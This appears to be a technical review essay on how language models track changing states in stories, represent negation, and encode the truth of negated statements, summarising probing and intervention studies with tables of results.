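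The results for a single vector without a transition model are the relevant ones for judging what the model itself represents. A linear probe read 42.0% of object locations, and a small non-linear probe read 50.9% of people's locations and 74.6% of holders. Some of that accuracy may come from guessing common answers, such as "nobody" for the holder. These figures are consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that one vector records the whole scene poorly.

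### Small models and human readers

Human readers also lose track of objects in a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave 48 people short stories about someone tidying a room and asked where a particular object ended up. Accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects with interleaved movements when people typed the answer, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

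Drożdż and Heilbron tested the language models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the character later picking up the object from the right place and from the wrong one. Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely above guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made almost no errors at any level of difficulty. Replacing the objects with invented words or unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

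Pythia-410M is much smaller than GPT-3, which failed the box task with 175 billion parameters. Part of the explanation may be that the stories are easier than the box task. In the published examples, the answer is always the last container that the story connects with the object, so a model could look it up without keeping a running state. In some examples, the incorrect continuation names a container that the story hasn't mentioned, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words that have already appeared. In the box task, a model has to say what a box contains, so it must find several objects and leave out any that have been removed.

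The comparison with people is also limited because the participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a transformer has access to every earlier word as it answers. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their results don't identify the method the models use.

### How many changes fit into a fixed number of layers?

Gathering facts in parallel works best when each sentence names the things it affects. "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" doesn't name the objects being moved, so a model has to work out what Box 1 contained at that point. When Kim and Schuster included such sentences, almost all of the fine-tuned T5's mistakes involved them.

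A long chain of such changes is a problem for transformers, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. If a model applied one change per layer, 32 layers would allow 32 changes. But changes can also be combined before anyone knows what they apply to. Suppose someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again:

| | From box 1 | From box 2 | From box 3 |
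|---|---|---|---|
| First two swaps together | to 3 | to 1 | to 2 |
| Last two swaps together | to 3 | to 1 | to 2 |
| All four swaps | to 2 | to 3 | to 1 |

A model can compute the first two rows at the same time and then combine them, so four swaps take two rounds instead of four. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this method in transformers that they trained or fine-tuned to follow rearrangements. The number of changes the model had combined roughly doubled with each layer. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, then used the doubling method to choose among the rest. The researchers found no sign that any model went through the changes one by one.

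The middle layers of such a model represent partial rearrangements, such as "from box 1 to box 3". These correspond to stretches of the story rather than to the scene at any moment, so a probe designed to detect only scenes would miss them.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't work this way because the box texts name the objects explicitly, which makes doing so less necessary. The training also differed, in that Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the arrangement after every change, which models trained on ordinary text seldom have to do.

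Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved how many layers are enough. For any system with a fixed, finite set of states, there is a transformer that can track n changes with

layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 64 changes this gives 29 layers, and for 128 it gives 33. A model with 32 layers, like many small ones, therefore has enough for 64 changes, and one with 80 layers has enough for about 260,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for the hardest of these systems at every length.

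They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to follow rearrangements of five things. Following twice as many changes took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Making the vectors longer helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the vector length let them follow only about seven more changes.

The formula describes what some transformer could do, but not what training on ordinary text produces. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this with sequences of up to 64,000 changes to variables, at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable's value never changes. The next three levels, in increasing difficulty, are overwriting a value, changing it by an amount, and swapping two variables. Putting the key in the blue box is like overwriting, since the new location doesn't depend on the old one. Exchanging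 the contents of two boxes is a swap.

Olmo-3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, reached about 90% on overwriting but did no better than chance on swaps at any length. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Existing theory doesn't fully predict which of these tasks transformers will learn. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks with nearly the same structure that may differ sharply in whether transformers can handle inputs longer than the ones they trained on. Earlier accounts of what transformers can compute don't explain the difference.

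### Writing the state down

A model that reasons in writing can get around the limit on layers. After each change, it can write out the new contents of the boxes, which become part of its input. The text would then contain the running state that Tang and colleagues failed to find inside the model. To work out the next state, the model would need only the last written state and one more sentence of the story, however long the story has been.

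Writing out steps helps only if the model writes enough of them, though. Merrill and Sabharwal show that logarithmic growth in the number of steps, relative to the number of changes, does not enable a transformer with a fixed number of layers to solve the hard cases. An example of such growth is ten steps for 1,024 changes and eleven for 2,048. Adding layers is more efficient in this respect, since the number of layers only needs to grow logarithmically.

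Listing the contents of every box can improve accuracy, even when the model writes the list only at the end. Tang and colleagues gave CodeLlama-13B two worked examples and asked for the contents of either one box or all of them. When the scored box had changed twice, the model's accuracy was 12.3% if it described only that box and 37.6% if it listed every box. Llama-3.1-70B gained less, and for some numbers of changes it gained nothing. A model that gathers facts only about the box it is currently describing can still produce a full list, because it can gather the facts for each box when it reaches that box's line.

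Tang and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning helps because the model then has to preserve its tags over a shorter distance. Their evidence for this is mixed. The tag at the box number weakens as the text goes on, but for removals the model uses the tag at the object's name, which stays fairly stable. The explanation fits added objects better, since the tag at the box number does affect the answer there.

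Writing down states can also introduce errors. If a model writes that the key is in the red box after Anna has moved it to the blue one, it can retrieve that sentence in later steps as it would a sentence from the original story, and may carry the error forward.

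## How does a model represent a negated word or phrase?

A scene can contain boxes, keys and discs, but nothing in it corresponds to the word "not". In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the sign for negation "corresponds to nothing in reality". "The key is in the blue box" and "The key is not in the blue box" have opposite senses, but the key's actual location determines whether each is true. *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a child who holds a finger just above a sibling's arm and says "I'm not touching them". The statement is true, but an observer sees only a finger close to an arm.

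A representation that matches the scene part by part therefore needs some other way to handle "not". Suppose there are four boxes, and the text says only that the key is not in the blue one. There are at least three options:

| Option | What the internal state contains | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Construct the alternative | The key in another box | The text doesn't say which of the other three |
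| Suppress the denied item | A weak link, or none, between the key and the blue box | The result may look as if the text had never mentioned the blue box |
| Mark the item as denied | The key in the blue box, with a mark for "no" | The mark has no effect unless later processing uses it |

The theory of mental models uses a mark of this kind, a special symbol for negation. Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*, write it as "¬" and describe negation as a concept whose meaning lies outside any of the senses. They say a denial refers to all the possibilities that the denied statement leaves out. In the example of the four boxes, these are the three possibilities in which the key is in the red, green or yellow box.

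### Models that respond to "not" and still get the answer wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters and no further training to follow instructions. The models completed prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with plain versions in which "indeed" replaced "not". Each of the 648 pairs of prompts had one correct answer for the plain version, such as "frog", and one for the negated version, such as "dog". A model was right on a prompt if it gave the correct answer a higher score than the other answer in the pair.

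Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" changed the relative scores of the two words in the right direction. Suppose a model scores "frog" 5 points above "dog" in the plain prompt and 1 point above it in the negated one. The model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair counts toward sensitivity because "not" reduced the lead of "frog" by 4 points.

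| Model | Right, plain | Right, negated | Sensitivity | Right, negated, with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The training history of OLMo 2 suggests that the models' accuracy of about 50% was not due to guessing. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, as one would expect if it had first learned to answer as if "not" were absent.

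The last column comes from an intervention. From a chosen layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues let the final token attend only to itself and to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information, so it could receive nothing more from the prompt's words. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, so some late attention heads must promote words that go with the denied concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian". The figures use the best-performing layer for each model, so they somewhat overstate the benefit, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

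### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process "not". Early attention heads copy information about the word to the last token of the negated phrase, where a linear classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4 of Llama. This shows only that the information has reached that token, since the classifier could succeed even if the model had not combined "not" with "amphibian".

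In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carries information from the phrase to the final token. Switching off attention there made the model much less accurate on negated prompts, whereas switching it off around layer 17 made it more accurate. Converting each attention layer's output directly into scores for words shows what the middle layers contribute. The highest-scoring words included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

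Zhou and colleagues used another language model to search for such words throughout the data. In more than 80% of prompts, it found a word related to the negated phrase among the ten highest-scoring words of at least one layer. In more than 30%, it found a word related to the denied concept among the lowest-scoring ones. They conclude that models both construct an alternative and suppress the denied concept, and that construction contributes more.

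The 80% figure rests on a lenient criterion. The search covered ten words in each of nine layers, and one match was enough. The judging model was told to accept "Remaining" as a sign of "not biodegradable", because something that doesn't decompose remains. Running the same count on the plain prompts would show how often such words appear anyway.

The comparison between 80% and 30% may also understate suppression. If an attention head normally raises the score for "frog" and stops doing so after "not", it doesn't push the word to the bottom of the list, so the search would miss this kind of suppression.

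### What is not the capital of Spain?

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that kind of suppression in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They took questions about facts, documents and pictures from six collections and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. For example, any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?".

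Each model received the plain and the negated question separately, with the rest of the input unchanged, so it had not seen the plain question when it answered the negated one. The paper doesn't report a system prompt for the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, or how much they could reason before answering. The results may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

When a question was negated, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer in 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Gemma 3-27B. When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as another city.

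These questions are strange enough that someone might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but they didn't check how people would answer them, so the rates don't show how much worse the models are than people.

When asked a negated question, the six open models repeated their answer to the plain question more often if they had been more confident in it. One would expect the opposite if a model used its knowledge of the answer to rule it out. The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and they were usually more likely to repeat the plain question's answer when it was one of these.

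### A shared signal and a favourite answer

To find out how models produce a different answer, Yoon and colleagues studied cases where the models did so, mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. As in Zhou and colleagues' models, "not" had little direct effect on the final token. Its influence went first to the words that specify the answer's category, such as "the capital of", then reached the final token in the middle layers.

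Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final token's vector for each plain question from its vector for the negated one. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the answer was, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean. They call this shared direction the negation signal. When they removed it from the final token's vector, the model went back to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.

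Removing the signal had less effect in some other models. At the layers used in the main comparison, removing it raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3-4B-IT, but only from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5-9B. Removing it made no difference in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, though removing it at an earlier layer moved the model's preference part of the way back.

In Gemma, the negation signal works somewhat like the mark in mental-model theory, because it indicates that something is denied without specifying what. Like the "removed" tag in the box stories, it can give the right result without encoding the whole denied fact.

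In the later layers, an attention head that normally helps retrieve "Madrid" reduces its attention to "Spain" from 36% to 9%. Other heads strengthen the category "city", so the model still produces a city. A group of MLP neurons raises the scores of particular cities relative to the original answer. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the plain question restored the original answer in 56% of cases.

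Yoon and colleagues describe the neurons as promoting an alternative, but much of their effect is suppression. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" reduced the probability of the original answer by a factor of about 3,900 (geometric mean) and also reduced the probability of the alternative by a factor of about 3.

The researchers then used Distributed Alignment Search to find one subspace for the answer's category and another for the specific answer within that category. Negation left the category subspace largely unchanged, but in the other subspace it moved the state in a similar direction whatever the original answer was, towards the model's default answer for that category. If the default city is Paris, this gives a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" but a wrong one to the same question about France.

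The model therefore doesn't seem to represent "any city except Madrid". When it answers correctly, the reason may be only that its default answer isn't the excluded one, rather than that its internal state matches the denied fact. By the standard of exploited correspondence, correct answers are weak evidence that the model represents what the question excludes.

### Amplifying the correction

The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. The share of attention that the head above gives to "Spain" then falls only to 17%. Doubling the neurons' response corrected about 41% of the repeated answers. Removing what five heads retrieve from words such as "Spain" corrected only 5%.

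Yoon and colleagues suggest that the correction is sometimes too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. Their test only partly supports this, because in all four models the heads they examined supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes. The link between confidence and repetition still needs another explanation.

Their training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), makes the correction stronger when the model is more confident. It takes the change in each word's score that "not" already causes and multiplies it by a factor β:

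target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Madrid scores 10 and Paris 4 for the plain question, and Madrid 7 and Paris 6 for the negated one. Negation shifts the scores in the right direction, but the model still answers "Madrid". The method multiplies these shifts, −3 for Madrid and +2 for Paris, by β, and increases β until Paris leads by 6 points, as Madrid did originally. With β = 2.4, the target scores are 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 for Madrid and 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 for Paris. Training then adjusts the model to produce these scores for the negated question while keeping its answers to plain questions the same.

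After training on one collection of factual questions, Gemma 3-12B-IT changed its answer on 97% of negated questions from that collection, up from 58%. On the other five collections, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. Its average score on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised the rate of change about as much, but the model then kept repeating the same few answers. A third method, which trained the model to prefer an alternative to the original answer, often produced answers of the wrong category.

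ALiT amplifies the mechanism that the model already has. It does not teach the model to work out which answers the question rules out. In a separate breakdown, even after ALiT, the model changed its answer less often when its favourite was the answer to avoid (40%) than when it was not (67%), which suggests that the favourites remain a problem. Both figures are below the overall 85%, so they may come from a different set of questions.

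### Two mechanisms or two tasks?

Zhou and colleagues find a specific alternative, such as "solid", in the middle layers. Yoon and colleagues find a general signal there, followed by suppression and a push towards a favoured answer. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Something that is not a gas is usually a solid or a liquid, so the model has a natural concept to construct, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, a group we have no word for.

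The questions also differ in what the model must avoid. Yoon and colleagues' question doesn't contain the answer "Madrid", so the model can avoid it by failing to retrieve it. A model asked to name an animal that is not an amphibian must avoid frogs, newts and toads, so blocking one answer would not be enough.

Zhou and colleagues also used a different method from Yoon and colleagues. Their search for low-scoring words would have missed a head that merely stops retrieving an answer. They studied base models, while Yoon and colleagues mostly studied models trained to follow instructions. The two studies' explanations of failure may also overlap, because the late head that promotes the plain answer could be the same head that doesn't stop retrieving it.

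Some of Zhou and colleagues' constructed alternatives might be defaults. "America" fits "not in Asia", but it also fits "not in Europe" and "not in Africa". If the middle layers promote "America" for all three, the model may be using a default instead of building an alternative from the negated phrase. Researchers could test this with "not in America", where a default would give the wrong continent. They could also vary the number of alternatives in a story, for instance by saying that a key is not in the blue box when there are two boxes or four.

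### What people do with "not red"

In *How negation is understood*, Orenes, Beltrán and Santamaría (2014) varied the number of alternatives in this way with human participants. They told participants either that a figure could be red or green, or that it could be red, green, yellow or blue. They then tracked participants' eyes as they looked at four figures and heard "The figure is not red". People shifted their gaze to the green figure when there were two possible colours, but kept looking at the red one when there were four. They conclude that people switch to the alternative when there is only one and otherwise keep the denied idea in mind with a symbol for negation.

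This supports the view that the task accounts for part of the difference between the two studies of language models. But the models and the people seem to differ when there are many alternatives. People kept their attention on the denied colour, whereas Gemma reduced its attention to the word that leads to the denied answer. (The two kinds of attention are different things, so this is only a loose comparison.)

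According to *"Looking at" Negation*, Bertrand Russell thought that to deny that something is blue, one first considers it to be blue and then rejects the idea. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues found something similar in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024). In their experiment, 78 people rated phrases such as "really not good" by moving a cursor along a scale from "bad" to "good". About half a second after "good" appeared, the cursor drifted towards "good". From 0.7 seconds, it moved towards "bad", but the final ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than the ratings for "bad" itself. A second group of 55 people gave similar results.

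Recordings of brain activity fitted this pattern. The adjective was harder to decode after "not", but the activity for "not good" did not turn into the activity for "bad". Zhou and colleagues cite this study as evidence for construction, although Zuanazzi and colleagues, who ran it, describe the mechanism as a kind of suppression.

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people, who on some accounts use the original meaning to work out what to exclude. Psychologists disagree about whether people always do this. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes a rival account, in which listeners can represent the actual situation directly, such as a whole coconut for "The coconut is not broken". The human experiments also tested how people understand short descriptions, not how they answer questions about what is not a capital.

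There is better evidence that people sometimes work through the possibilities that a denial leaves open. Khemlani and colleagues asked participants which combinations of clothes were possible if Bob denied wearing "a yellow shirt *and* blue trousers", and which were possible if he denied wearing "a yellow shirt *or* blue trousers". Denying "and" leaves three combinations, since Bob may have worn only the shirt, only the trousers, or neither. Denying "or" leaves only "neither". People did worse when more combinations remained, as the theory of mental models predicts, whereas a theory based on formal logical rules predicts the reverse. A bias towards a single answer could not produce the full set of combinations.

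### Other forms of "not" and what they apply to

Zhou and colleagues' prompts all contain an explicit negative word, so they leave out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) found that removing a group of attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small had an effect in the same direction for five explicit forms: "never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" and "can't". On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the effect was tiny and in the opposite direction, so the role of these heads may depend on the kind of sentence.

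The direction is hard to interpret because the model was scored as failing whenever "not" made a word less likely. But "Paris" should become less likely after "The capital of France is not", so the model's 100% failure rate on capitals may mean that it responded to "not" correctly every time.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) examines whether models can tell which part of a sentence "not" applies to, which linguists call its scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten worked examples of a task and extracted a vector from the models' activations. They then inserted this vector while the model processed a new sentence without examples, to see whether it would still perform the task. They tested only sentences that the model had handled correctly when given examples.

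The vector worked for finding the negative word in up to about 90% of cases in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. It worked for marking the scope in between 0% and 50% of cases. The models seem to have a reusable procedure for finding "not", but a much less reliable one for identifying what it negates.

The format of the answer explains some of this gap. When given examples, Qwen copied out the words in the scope correctly 76% of the time but named the last of them correctly only 33% of the time. It never succeeded in marking the scope with a row of zeros and ones. A model might also use scope correctly when processing a sentence without being able to identify it when asked, just as people understand sentences they could not analyse.

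The scope of a negation determines which relation a text denies. In "The key is in the red box, not in the blue box", the "not" applies only to the blue box. A general negation signal at the final token can't represent this scope by itself, because it is the same whichever box the text denies. The model would also have to bind the negation to the right box.

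## Do models represent whether a negated statement is true?

A model that binds "not" to the right relation may still not represent whether the whole statement is true. To judge "Paris is not in Japan", the model has to combine a fact about Paris with the "not", and it can't do this by adding the two.

### Why addition is not enough

Let f be +1 if the city is in the country that the statement names and −1 if it isn't. Let p be the polarity, +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth of the statement, τ, is their product:

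| Statement | f | p | τ = f × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in France. | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
| Paris is not in Japan. | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) |

Suppose a linear probe computes a score af + bp + c, which should be above 0 for true statements and below 0 for false ones. The two true statements require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives 2c > 0. The two false ones require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0. No c satisfies both, so no linear probe can read truth from f and p alone. (A product of this kind also defeated the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.)

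If a single linear probe separates true from false across both plain and negated statements, the model must have computed something like the product of f and p and stored it in addition to f and p. The test has to include both kinds of statement because τ is always −f among negated ones. A probe trained only on negated statements can therefore score perfectly by reading f and reversing the sign, even if the "not" didn't affect the model's representation.

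### Truth directions and the word "not"

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes two early attempts to read truth from activations. Burns and colleagues took pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searched, without labels, for a direction along which the two members of each pair lie far apart. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled, un-negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this classifier failed when they inserted "not" into such statements, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. The underlying fact f is one such feature.

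Marks and Tegmark studied the LLaMA-2 models using statements about cities. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for plain and negated statements, as it would be if the model had encoded only f. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that.

The later alignment also counts against the simpler explanation that the model encodes only how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 among negated city statements, so a direction that tracked probability would tend to rank false statements above true ones.

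To test whether LLaMA-2-13B uses such a direction, Marks and Tegmark learned one from plain and negated statements about cities. They then shifted the model's states along it while the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. Shifting the states for false statements moved the labels 85% of the way to those for true statements, and the reverse shift moved them 97% of the way. A direction learned from probable and improbable text that stated no facts moved them 70% and 54% of the way. None of the vocabulary statements were negated, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model uses the product of fact and polarity.

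*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why training on text might produce truth directions. If true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, a model can better predict what comes next by recognising which kind of text it has been given. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data of this sort first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones.

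### One direction for the fact and one for the truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

activation = average for the dataset + τ t_G + τp t_P

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Because τ = fp and p² = 1, τp = f. So t_P encodes the underlying fact, f, and t_G encodes the product fp, which is the truth value τ of the statement as written.

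They found both directions in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. A classifier based on them distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

The formula also predicts what happens to a probe trained only on plain statements. There τ and f are equal, so the probe can't tell the two directions apart and learns roughly their sum, t_G + t_P. For a negated statement f = −τ, and the probe's score, leaving out the average, is

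(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the model encodes the fact more strongly than the truth, the bracket is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the two are equally strong, the probe performs at chance. If truth is stronger, the probe works on negated statements even though it was trained without any.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a clear example of the first case in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is always reversed. The general direction, fitted to both kinds, scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The truth directions for plain and negated statements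 had a cosine similarity of −0.415, whereas they would have been exact opposites (−1) if the model had stored only the fact. This small model therefore seems to store the product too, but less strongly than the fact.

Whether t_P or t_G is stronger also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes got negated statements almost completely backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them correctly in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used for LLaMA3-8B, each explained about a third, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.

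Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage of the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions. They describe the early probes as picking up the polarity of the sentence. That can't be quite right, because the probes separate true plain statements from false ones, even though all plain statements have the same polarity. The results fit better with the idea that the early layers retrieve the fact and the middle layers combine it with the "not".

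### Do stronger models have a more consistent direction?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failures on negated statements came from the models and not from the probes. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics, out of six, on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
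| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Simple probes did about as well as more flexible ones in all but the weakest models. When Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, the probes could barely separate true from false even among plain statements, so the probes had not created the truth direction themselves.

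Bao and colleagues conclude that not all models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. The trend is clear, but they tested only one layer per model and counted any AUC above 0.5 as success. By the formula above, a probe scores above 0.5 roughly when the chosen layer encodes truth more strongly than the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two equally strong in the instruct version. A failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model never computes the product.

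They also trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to both, though less well to "or" on three topics. This is an easier test than negation because a model could pass it by adding up the truth values of the two parts. If true is 1 and false is −1, the sum is 2 when both parts are true, 0 when only one is, and −2 when neither is. A threshold between 0 and 2 then gives "and", and one between −2 and 0 gives "or".

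### When the text supplies the fact

In all these experiments, the model needed facts that weren't in the prompt, such as where a city is or what a word means. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, by Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), tests the same product when the prompt supplies the facts. Each prompt contains one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must answer T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, or U if the assumptions don't settle it.

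Doan and colleagues propose that the model compares the claim with each assumption in two ways. The match, m, is 1 if the subject, verb and object are all the same and 0 otherwise. The agreement, ρ, is the product of the two polarities, so it is +1 if both sentences affirm the event or both deny it, and −1 otherwise. The answer depends on

r = m × ρ

with +1 giving T, −1 giving F and 0 giving U. In the example, m = 1 and ρ = (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim were about PlaceB, m would be 0 and the "not" would make no difference. This separation of an event from its polarity is the same as in the notation of situation semantics.

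Three of seven open-weight models scored above 85% on all the behavioural tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed, answering T to nearly everything. The researchers analysed two that passed, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct. Given three assumptions, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 98.9% of the time. Adding or removing a "not" in the matching assumption changed its preference between T and F 37 times as much as the same edit to one of the other assumptions.

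They then used Distributed Alignment Search, which learns directions that can be swapped between runs, to look for each variable inside the models. The table gives the share of swaps in Qwen3-8B that had the predicted effect, at the best layer for each position:

| Variable | End of the claim | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% |
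| Agreement of the two | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Match | 90.7% | 62.9% |

Each figure is the score on the hardest of several controls. In one control, the other run reverses both polarities, so its answer matches the original, but copying only the claim's polarity from it should reverse the answer. Directions that merely carried the other run's answer would fail this control. The polarities of the single sentences seem to fade once the model has combined them, while their product stays available until the answer. The models also depend on the learned directions, since replacing the values along them with values from random examples lowered accuracy at the end of the claim by 36 to 60 percentage points more than doing the same with random directions, across both models and all four variables.

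The agreement directions were learned only with "did not", but they also worked with "never", "it is not the case that" and even "failed to", which contains no negative word. On 620 examples from a collection of natural sentence pairs, copying the agreement had the predicted effect, either preserving or reversing the preference between T and F, in 84% to 95% of cases.

Another transfer failed, in which the researchers copied the state that was supposed to encode agreement from a text where no assumption matched the claim into one where an assumption did. When the copied agreement was the opposite of the original, Qwen3-8B's answer reversed in 99.9% of cases, as predicted. When it was the same, the answer should have stayed the same but did so in only 11% of cases, so the swap reversed the answer almost regardless of which agreement was copied.

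The search itself may be part of the problem. Whenever the training data copied from a non-matching text into a matching one, the two texts had opposite agreement, so the search could succeed by always reversing the answer. The model also doesn't need to compute agreement when nothing matches, since the answer is U either way. When something matches, agreement is equivalent to the decision between T and F, so the experiments can't show whether the directions encode a comparison of polarities or just its result.

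The proposal covers only simple sentences about named people. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" implies that John did not visit PlaceA, but the formula gives U because the subjects differ.

### When the answer ignores what a probe can read

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with models' own answers in six base models and their fine-tuned versions. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The measure, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the scores of true and false statements. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and a negative d′ means false statements tend to score higher. With 748 pairs, d′ can't exceed 4.54.

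| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

A d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, and −0.88 to about 0.27. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable because these models rarely answered with "True" or "False".

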